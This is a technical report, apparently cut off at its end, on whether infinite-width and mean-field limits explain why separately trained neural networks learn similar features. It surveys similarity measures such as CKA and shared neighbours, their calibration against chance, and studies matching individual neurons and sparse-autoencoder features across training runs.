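# Whether infinite-width and mean-field limits explain the features that neural networks learn

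## What is to be explained and what a limit theory is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and a deep network passes its input through several layers in turn. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

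Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights after training, but researchers often find that they represent their inputs in similar ways. This tendency is known as representational universality. One explanation comes from theorists who study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer. They argue that the randomness of the starting weights averages out in such a network, so every training run arrives at the same internal representation. How far this applies to networks of the size people train is an open question.

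### One small network

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary:

f(x) = s × Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to N.

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Neuron i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ of the same length, and wᵢ · x is their inner product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The nonlinear function φ is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The value φ(wᵢ · x) is the neuron's activation on x, and the output weight aᵢ sets how much that activation contributes to the result. N is the width. In larger architectures, width can mean, for example, the number of channels in a convolutional network or the size of the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*).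 The scale s is fixed for a given N and shrinks as N grows. How fast it shrinks determines whether the network approaches the lazy limit, where features stay as they started, or the mean-field limit, where they change.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss the examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step usually uses only a few examples, so the order of the data also affects the result. The seed is the random choice of starting weights and data order. Each draw of the starting weights gives a different function, so Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, study a probability distribution over trained networks, of which any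 single network is one sample.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give an example of a network of this form in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. It had 200 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, and was trained to imitate a smaller network of three ReLU neurons. When the scale was small, the incoming weight vectors grew, and their directions clustered around those of the three target neurons. When the scale was 300 times larger, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. If the small-scale run were repeated with a new seed, the 200 weight vectors would start at different random values. The recurrence question is whether they would still gather around the same directions, with the same share of neurons around each.

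### What "the same feature" can mean

Comparing the two runs weight by weight fails as a test because the order of the neurons doesn't affect the function. Swapping any two neurons in the small network, along with their incoming and output weights, only reorders the terms in the sum over i, so f(x) is the same for every input. With 200 neurons, there are 200! equivalent orderings, about 10³⁷⁵. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. In a deep network, each hidden layer can be reordered independently without changing the function, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

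Before training, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, so nothing distinguishes one neuron from another. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 17 to play the same role in two training runs, and "the same feature" across runs cannot mean the same weight in the same place.

Authors use "feature" in different senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Four senses matter for the infinite-width account.

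A feature can be the response of a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher alters the neuron's activation, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. Many other neurons respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

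A feature can also be a direction in the layer's activation space. The layer's N activations on an input x form a vector h(x) in this space, with one coordinate per neuron. A direction v corresponds to a weighted combination of neurons, and the inner product v · h(x) measures how strongly the feature is present. Directions need not be perpendicular, so a layer can hold more features than it has neurons, but with some interference between them.

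Some features need more room than a line. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites work in which the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in activation space. A circle takes up a plane, and two networks could share the plane while placing their axes differently inside it. So a feature can be a subspace. The distinction has practical bite for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into a long list of directions, only a few of them active at once. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), autoencoders with different seeds share only part of their directions, but the directions that rarely find a partner concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. (The seeds there belong to the autoencoders, so this is evidence about the measuring instrument as much as about the network.)

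The remaining sense is the geometry of the whole layer, recorded in the feature kernel:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · x′).

For a hundred test inputs, this is a table with a hundred rows and a hundred columns. A large entry means that the layer responds strongly and similarly to the two inputs. The table does not single out any neuron or direction. Each entry is a sum with one term per neuron, so swapping neurons does not change the table. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that many measures of similarity between networks depend on the activations only through this table.

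Whether two networks have the same features can depend on the sense of "feature" used, as in a two-neuron example adapted from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the first network, input A produces the activations (1, 0) and input B produces (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one input. The second network rotates this activation space by 45 degrees, so A produces (0.71, 0.71) and B produces (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both inputs, and both feature directions have moved, but the two vectors still have length 1 and inner product 0, and they still span the same plane. The networks therefore differ when compared by neurons or literal directions but agree when compared by subspaces or kernels.

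Such a rotation is harmless only in some parts of a network. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and can never output a negative value such as −0.71, so the neuron axes of a ReLU layer are preferred axes. The vector that a transformer passes between layers has no preferred axes, as Barez and colleagues explain, so it can be rotated without harm. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, concludes that runs with different seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation of this kind.

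Theorists and interpretability researchers also use the word "feature" differently. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) observes that in interpretability, a feature is a component that matches some human concept, usually without a precise definition. In deep learning theory, "feature learning" means that a certain kernel changes during training, a definition that is exact but hard to interpret. A correct theorem about kernels may therefore not answer an interpretability researcher's question about neurons.

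Theiss and colleagues prove that networks can compute the same function without working the same way inside. Adding a neuron with output weight zero to the small network leaves f unchanged but adds a term to the kernel. With a ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weight also leaves f unchanged, but quadruples that neuron's contribution to the kernel. By combining such changes, they built wide networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated kernels. So when separately trained networks do learn similar features, something beyond their shared outputs must account for the similarity.

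### Three kinds of recurrence

The narrowest kind of recurrence is across seeds. Architecture, width, data and training procedure stay fixed, and only the starting weights and the order of the data differ.

Researchers can test whether features recur across widths by comparing a narrow network with a wider one of the same design. The neurons can't be matched one to one because the wider network has more of them, but the kernel has the same number of rows and columns at every width. Atanasov and colleagues compared image classifiers of several widths and found that their final-layer kernels matched. They scaled the starting weights and learning rates by a rule that keeps features changing at every width.

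The broadest kind holds across architectures, datasets and even modalities. Simon and colleagues collect reports of similar representations in networks trained on photographs of objects and on photographs of places, in networks trained with and without human labels, and in vision models and language models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) took 162 trained vision models and scored how widely each one's internal dimensions recur in the others. The trained models averaged 0.196, compared with 0.031 for a baseline with no learning. The standard deviation was 0.112, so some dimensions are shared far more widely than others.

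It is unclear how much of this will survive scrutiny. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge. They judge the evidence for the strong form to be thinner and often fragile. Whether representations appear to converge depends heavily on the choice of similarity measure.

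The three kinds also differ in what could explain them. Averaging over many neurons could remove the effect of the seed when everything else is fixed. It could also make two networks of different widths agree, if both are wide. But each combination of architecture and data has its own infinite-width limit, and averaging doesn't make different limits coincide. The most striking recurrences, such as a vision model and a language model sharing a geometry, therefore have to be explained some other way, perhaps by the structure of the data.

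### What a limit theory is

The standard comparison is with a gas. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. Pressure comes from molecules striking the walls, and the number of strikes varies from moment to moment. Physicists derive the law by letting the number of molecules and the volume grow together without bound. In that limit the fluctuations become negligible next to the average, leaving an exact relation between a few large-scale quantities. Real containers hold finitely many molecules, but a litre of air holds more than 10²². Relative fluctuations shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of molecules, so here they are about one part in 10¹¹, too small for a pressure gauge to detect.

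Theorists hope to treat neurons in the same way. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) sets out a dictionary between physics and deep learning, in which a heavily overparameterized network corresponds to a gas in the limit of infinitely many particles.

Suppose each entry of wᵢ in the small network is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution before training. For an input x of length 1, wᵢ · x is then also a standard normal variable. With a ReLU, the kernel entry K(x, x) is an average of N independent terms, each with mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 1.12, so the entry has mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 1.12/√N. Its standard deviation across seeds is about 0.08 at width 200 and 0.008 at width 20,000. This shrinkage is called concentration. In the infinite-width limit the spread is zero, so any two seeds start with the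 same kernel.

The limit also permits a simpler description of the network. Instead of listing N neurons, one specifies the neuron distribution ρ(a, w), the probability distribution from which their weights can be regarded as drawn. With the scale s set to 1/N, the sum turns into an average over that distribution:

f(x) = ∫ a φ(w · x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

The order of the neurons has dropped out, as it should in a system where swapping them makes no difference.

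The comparison with a gas is weaker once training begins. Molecules in an ideal gas hardly interact, but each neuron's gradient depends on the whole network's error, which depends on every other neuron. The weights therefore stop being independent after the first step, and it takes a proof to show that concentration still holds. Layers also have hundreds or thousands of neurons, not 10²², so the leftover randomness is easy to measure. A limit can also discard what it was meant to explain. Roberts and Yaida analyse an infinite-width limit in which hidden representations stay at their random starting values, and they conclude that it is a poor model of deep networks. Other choices of scale avoid this problem, but philosophers still dispute whether an infinite system can explain anything about a real one.

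This report examines the claim that real networks learn similar features because they approximate a common infinite-width limit. According to this claim, as the layers get wider with the architecture, data and training procedure otherwise fixed, the randomness between runs averages out and all runs approach the same neuron distribution and feature kernel. A neuron in one run need not have an exact match in another, since two runs would resemble two large samples from the same population, with similar statistics but different members.

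Agreement between runs would also not be enough to show that a network is close to its limit, because networks of the same width could in principle all differ from the limit in the same way. Atanasov and colleagues divide the difference between a finite network and its limit into a random part, which varies with the seed, and a bias, which is the same for all seeds. Averaging the outputs of many runs removes the random part, but in their experiments the averaged networks still did worse than wider ones. Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, and they say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

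To judge the claim, one first needs a measure of similarity that chance agreement cannot inflate, and must use it to record what recurs, down to individual neurons. One then has to choose a limit, derive what it predicts about separate runs, and test whether real networks are close to it and whether it predicts the particular features they learn. One also has to rule out shared data and other rival causes. All of this is needed before one can decide whether the limit explains the recurrence or only approximates the networks that show it.

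## Measuring whether two networks represent inputs in the same way

Reordering or rotating the neurons of a layer can leave what a network computes unchanged, so a fair comparison of two layers has to ignore such differences. Researchers usually feed the same n inputs to both networks and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The layers can differ in width, since only the rows have to match. Several measures reduce the two tables to a single score, and they differ in how much of the geometry they discard.

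### Four measures

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. One first subtracts each neuron's average activation, then takes the inner product of every pair of rows. This gives each network its own n-by-n feature kernel, K for the first and L for the second. CKA treats the two kernels as long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

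CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. This version is called linear CKA because it uses plain inner products; other versions replace them with a nonlinear similarity function.

CKA stays the same when the activation space is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Some earlier measures stay the same under any invertible linear map, including such stretching, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that this makes them useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, and the rows of its table are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map turns its activations into those of any other such layer. These measures therefore give every such layer the same score.

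CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most, because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and a hundred others with variance 1. The first direction has half of the total variance but accounts for 99% of the score. Two networks with such layers could share only that direction and still score 0.99. Something similar happened in the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared. Networks trained from two different seeds shared about ten dimensions of the last hidden layer, one for each class in the dataset.

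Procrustes alignment compares the activations directly. It finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y as close as possible to X, and the score depends on the remaining distance, ‖X − YQ‖. Like CKA, it ignores rotations. The score is best only when the distance between every pair of inputs is the same in both networks.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a much more lenient measure. For each input, it lists the k closest inputs in each network and computes the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. It ignores how far away the neighbours are, what order they come in, and how the inputs outside the lists are arranged.

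The neighbour score can miss large differences in how two networks arrange the same inputs. Suppose one network places six inputs along a line at positions 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, forming three close pairs. A second network keeps the pairs but swaps the last two, placing the same inputs at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. Every input still has the same nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is a perfect 1, while linear CKA is only 0.25.

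Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can work with the activations of another. The experimenter joins the first layers of network f to the last layers of network g and trains only a linear layer between them. If the hybrid performs well, then f's activations contain the information that g's later layers require, in a form that a linear map can recover. Stretching f's activations doesn't affect the result, and neither does information in f that g doesn't use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from 2015, in which Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places. The hybrid still performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

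Kornblith and colleagues tested several similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of the older measures based on canonical correlation. This is good evidence that something recurs across training runs, but it shows only that layers at the same depth are more similar to each other than to layers at other depths. They could still differ a good deal.

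### What unrelated layers score

A CKA of 0.5 sounds like substantial agreement. Two layers that have nothing to do with each other can reach it.

Take two layers of width p whose activations are all independent standard normal numbers. Each diagonal entry of K is the inner product of an input's activations with themselves, a sum of p squares, so it is close to p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products with random signs, so it averages zero and has a typical size of √p. The same goes for L. In the numerator of CKA the off-diagonal products cancel, but the n diagonal products are all positive and add up to about np². In the denominator, the diagonal contributes np² and the roughly n² off-diagonal entries contribute about p each. Therefore

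CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n).

With n = 1,000 inputs, the score for unrelated layers is 0.09 at width 100, 0.5 at width 1,000 and 0.91 at width 10,000. The score rises, even though the layers are no more alike, because the diagonal increasingly dominates both kernels, and it contains only each input's similarity to itself.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version of this formula for layers of unequal width and show that plain CKA can fail to distinguish matched from mismatched data. They compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures, then shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Shuffling barely lowered plain CKA for the brain scans (fMRI) and did not lower it for the magnetic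 recordings (MEG). A corrected version, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, gave zero for the shuffled data. For the correctly paired data, it gave a small positive score with fMRI but not with MEG.

Width inflates CKA even when two layers share some signal. Suppose that half of the variance of every neuron comes from a signal common to both networks and the other half is private noise. With unlimited test inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With n inputs and width p, it is about (p + 0.25n)/(p + n), so with 1,000 inputs it rises from 0.32 at width 100 to 0.63 at width 1,000 and 0.93 at width 10,000. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that in a model of this kind, with the number of inputs fixed, measured CKA tends to 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity.

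The infinite-width account says that separately trained networks should become more alike as they get wider. Consistent with this, Kornblith and colleagues reported that CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as they widened the layers of their classifiers. But an uncorrected CKA score could rise with width whether or not the account is true.

Their result may not be an artefact, because the formula assumes that every neuron varies independently, whereas real neurons are strongly correlated. For correlated neurons, p has to be replaced by an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the summed variances along the layer's principal directions divided by the sum of the squared variances. The layer described earlier, with one high-variance direction and a hundred low-variance ones, has only four effective dimensions, and its chance score on 1,000 inputs is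 about 0.004. Widening a layer inflates CKA only to the extent that the added neurons increase the effective number of dimensions, which has to be checked case by case.

Neighbour scores do not have this problem, because the score expected by chance does not depend on network width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that chance is about 0.01.

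### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim of convergence comes from Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who held that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

Their first experiment compared 78 vision models, most trained on different image collections, some of which were synthetic. They showed each model 1,000 photographs of places and measured how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours any two models shared. They also measured how many of 19 standard image classification tasks each model could handle. Models that handled more tasks agreed more with one another. The weaker models differed from the strong ones and from one another.

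The second experiment compared vision models with language models. Because these cannot take the same inputs, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They then tested whether pictures that were neighbours in one model had captions that were neighbours in the other. The language models were from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included some trained on labelled images, some trained without labels, and some from the CLIP family, which is trained to match images to captions. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

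The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. CLIP models matched best, as one would expect from models trained with captions. More detailed captions also raised agreement.

The highest score was only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, meaning that the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. This is still many times the score of about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference between the models.

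They had also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. Their reason for preferring neighbours was that CKA demands agreement about unrelated things, such as exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, which may not matter. That is a reasonable choice, but it narrows the claim. Agreement about which pictures are closest to a given picture is a long way from a shared model of reality, or even a shared geometry. (Huh and colleagues also proposed several causes of convergence, which compete with the infinite-width account.)

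### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with a correction for chance. They used the same 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, and compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs of models. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. By the formula for independent neurons, unrelated layers would have CKA scores of about 0.16 at the bottom of that range and 0.89 at the top, so the effect of width could have been mistaken for convergence.

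Their correction works for any measure and needs no formula. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, recompute the score, and repeat this several hundred times. The shuffled scores show what the two models would reach without any real correspondence. The threshold t is the value that only 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is then

(observed score − t) / (1 − t),

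or zero if the observed score is below t. A perfect score stays at 1.

The example with half-shared neurons shows why this is a sensible scale. At width 1,000, with 1,000 inputs, the observed CKA is 0.625 and chance is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by the remaining 0.5 gives 0.25, the true value. The same arithmetic gives 0.25 at every other width. (The actual method comes out slightly lower, because its threshold is a little above average chance.)

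The search over layers needs a correction too. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance scores is likely to be well above the average. Deeper models would therefore seem more similar even if they shared nothing. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffle, with the same shuffle for every layer, and keeping the highest score each time.

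They then asked how closely each measure tracked the ability of the language model, before and after calibration. The table gives the correlations.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with the diagonal removed | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

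Most of the trend in CKA and Procrustes disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models because calibrating the measure takes a lot of computation. The second row suggests that width was not the only cause. Removing the diagonal corrects for width but not for the search over layers, and a correlation of 0.65 remained until Gröger and colleagues corrected for both.

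They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on a common global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern.

Calibration removed most of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs of models still scored significantly above chance on the global measures. Huh and colleagues based their main experiments on neighbours, so the correction weakens later claims based on CKA more than it weakens their original measurements.

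Gröger and colleagues also argued that an input has much the same neighbours in different models, but at different distances. Their evidence was that a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs fell to about zero after calibration. This test is weak because both kernels then have ones on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, which leaves little to compare. That is also why the uncalibrated scores were close to 1.

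### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in two ways at once. Shared neighbours is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA and Procrustes are global and also depend on numerical distances or similarities. Either difference could explain why one trend survived calibration and the other mostly did not.

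To separate them, You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the least total length, and scored each pair of networks by the fraction of links that appear in both trees. They applied this score to 12 language models and 17 vision models on the same Wikipedia pictures and captions, with the same calibration.

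All 204 pairs of models scored above chance on the tree measure, and more capable models generally scored higher, as they had on the neighbour measure. You et al. concluded that the models' representations converge in global structure as well as in local neighbourhoods.

However, the tree is less global than this suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour (provided no two distances are equal), and those links make up at least half of the tree. In the example with six inputs on a line, three of the tree's five links join the close pairs. Swapping the last two pairs changes the large-scale layout but keeps those three links, so the tree score is still 0.6. The strong rank correlation between the tree and neighbour scores across the 204 pairs (0.968) is therefore unsurprising. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

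Their test of distances is more informative. They kept the same neighbours and tree links but gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its lengths in the two networks matched. After rescaling each network's distances to a common range, they gave a link with lengths d₁ and d₂ the weight exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ), so a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows the effect of reducing τ. Its last two columns give the average rank correlation between a model's size and its neighbour agreement, within families of similar models.

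| τ | Weight of a link if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept | Correlation with language-model size | Correlation with vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The fall in agreement alone is not very informative. At τ = 0.01, two lengths that differ by even 1% lose most of their weight, and nobody would expect a language model and a vision model to match that closely. You and colleagues accept that some decline is automatic and rely more on the correlations with size. These correlations depend only on the order of the scores, so they would not change if a stricter test shrank every score in proportion.

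The correlations did fall, and the overall decline was statistically significant for both kinds of model and for both neighbours and trees. But at τ = 0.1, a demanding but reasonable standard, the correlation with language-model size had dropped by more than half, while the correlation with vision-model size had barely changed. Distances in larger vision models do seem to match those in language models better, at least roughly. At stricter settings, some of the decline may be noise, since only links that happen to match almost exactly still count.

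You et al. found the same weakening when they replaced distances with cosine similarities, estimated distances along the curved surface on which the activations lie, and compared video with text. Agreement about which inputs belong together is clearly the more robust finding. Whether that agreement is local or global matters less than Gröger et al. supposed, though the tree isn't enough to settle the question.

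### What remains to be explained

Shuffling removes the agreement that two networks would reach by chance, but not the agreement that they inherit from the inputs. Two photographs of the same beach already have similar pixels, so two networks may both place them close together without having learned anything. This is a serious possibility for wide networks because, by concentration, two seeds of the same wide design have nearly the same feature kernel before any training. Shuffling the photographs would destroy that match, so the calibrated score would correctly count it as real agreement, even though it isn't evidence of shared learning.

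Gröger and colleagues fed the same random noise to pairs of unrelated random networks and got calibrated scores of zero. Noise has no groups of similar items for both networks to preserve, but natural images do, so for natural images one also needs to compare trained networks with untrained ones. Kornblith and colleagues did this for classifiers trained on two related sets of small images. In the early layers, the trained networks were much more similar to each other than to untrained networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on the test data as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. It adds that there is no consensus yet on what representations are converging to.

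The infinite-width account predicts that wide networks that differ only in their seed should have matching feature kernels, which is a stronger condition than having the same neighbours. The kernel fixes every distance between inputs, because the squared distance between inputs x and x′ is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′). Two networks with identical kernels therefore have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. But two networks can share both and still have different kernels, as the six inputs on a line show, so shared neighbours can't establish that the networks have reached a common limit.

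The cross-modal results do not count against the view that infinite-width or mean-field limits explain learned features, since a vision model and a language model have different limits. That view would have to explain any kernel agreement between networks trained from different seeds that remains after correction for chance and for similarity already present in the inputs. CKA, Procrustes and neighbour scores all ignore rotations, so even a perfect score would not show whether a single neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other.

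## Checking whether individual neurons and features recur

To find out whether a particular neuron in one network has a counterpart in another, researchers have to pair the neurons up.

### Matching neurons by their activations

The usual method is to show both networks the same inputs and record each neuron's activation on each input. Two neurons are similar if their activations rise and fall together, as measured by the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation.

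Two methods turn the correlations into pairs. Semi-matching gives each neuron in the first network its most correlated partner in the second, so several neurons can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each neuron once and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose neuron A1 has correlations of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has correlations of 0.85 and 0.3, respectively. Semi-matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.3.

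In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) applied both methods to image classifiers. They trained four copies of a network modelled on AlexNet, an early convolutional design, from different starting weights. All four were almost equally accurate. They then checked which neurons in one copy had a partner in another with a correlation above 0.5, treating each convolutional channel as one neuron.

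| Convolutional layer | Number of neurons | Share with a partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a weak match. If a neuron responds to an equal mixture of k unrelated features, its correlation with a neuron that responds to only one of them is 1/√k, so even a mixture of four features reaches 0.5. Most neurons in the fourth layer had no partner that reached 0.5.

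One possible reason is that two networks use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one matching leaves one neuron without a good match. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty for using many of them. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, so small groups of neurons in the two networks seem to span similar subspaces. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The networks may have differed there, or the fitting procedure may have failed to find a good mapping.

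In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring neurons in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four copies, then averaged the four values.

A search through tens of thousands of candidates will always turn up some correlation by chance. To correct for this, they repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons instead of individual neurons, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original. This baseline also tests whether the neuron axes matter, because random mixtures would match as well as real neurons if features recurred only up to an arbitrary rotation.

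The researchers called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The researchers acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary. But a neuron that matched well in one copy usually matched about as well in the others, so the neurons that passed did not do so because of a chance match in a single comparison.

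The universal neurons were mostly inactive, with occasional strong activations, and their roles were usually easy to describe. Some responded to a single letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a 2025 follow-up, also compared five models. It reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that removing them significantly raises the loss.

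Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit for understanding most of a network's behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the infinite-width account, which treats the neurons in two runs as two samples from one population, so we would expect only some of them to match closely. It is more relevant to check whether the neurons in the two runs have the same statistics.

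There are signs that the overall distribution of neuron properties recurs across networks. Li and colleagues found that average activation varied a good deal from neuron to neuron within a network, but that the distribution of these averages was almost identical across networks. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar consistency in five copies of GPT-2 medium. In all five, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of words become steadily more common after the network's halfway point, and neurons that lower it outnumber them near the end, with little variation between copies.

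The infinite-width account would predict this, but so would any theory in which the same training procedure produces the same mix of neurons. Evidence for the infinite-width account in particular would have to show that differences between seeds shrink as layers widen. The shares of universal neurons don't show whether they do. GPT-2 small has narrower layers than GPT-2 medium and a larger share of universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about as narrow as GPT-2 small and has as small a share as GPT-2 medium.

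### Features from sparse autoencoders

If most neurons mix several features, one has to separate the features before matching them. Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool. An autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector h and computes a long list of non-negative numbers zⱼ, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild h from them:

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼ eⱼ.

Each eⱼ is a direction in activation space, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the eⱼ, b and the rule for computing zⱼ to bring ĥ close to h. The directions together form the dictionary, which might have 24,576 entries for a layer with 768 activations. In the common TopK version, the autoencoder keeps the k largest values of zⱼ and sets the rest to zero. Until the discussion returns to neurons, "feature" means one dictionary entry.

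Two autoencoders trained on the same network share an activation space, so researchers can compare the learned directions by cosine similarity. Directions from two different networks lie in different spaces, so researchers correlate activations instead.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They matched the features one to one, once by the directions that rebuild the activations and once by the weights that detect each feature. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Chance would not produce such matches, since the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction in 768 dimensions typically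 has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

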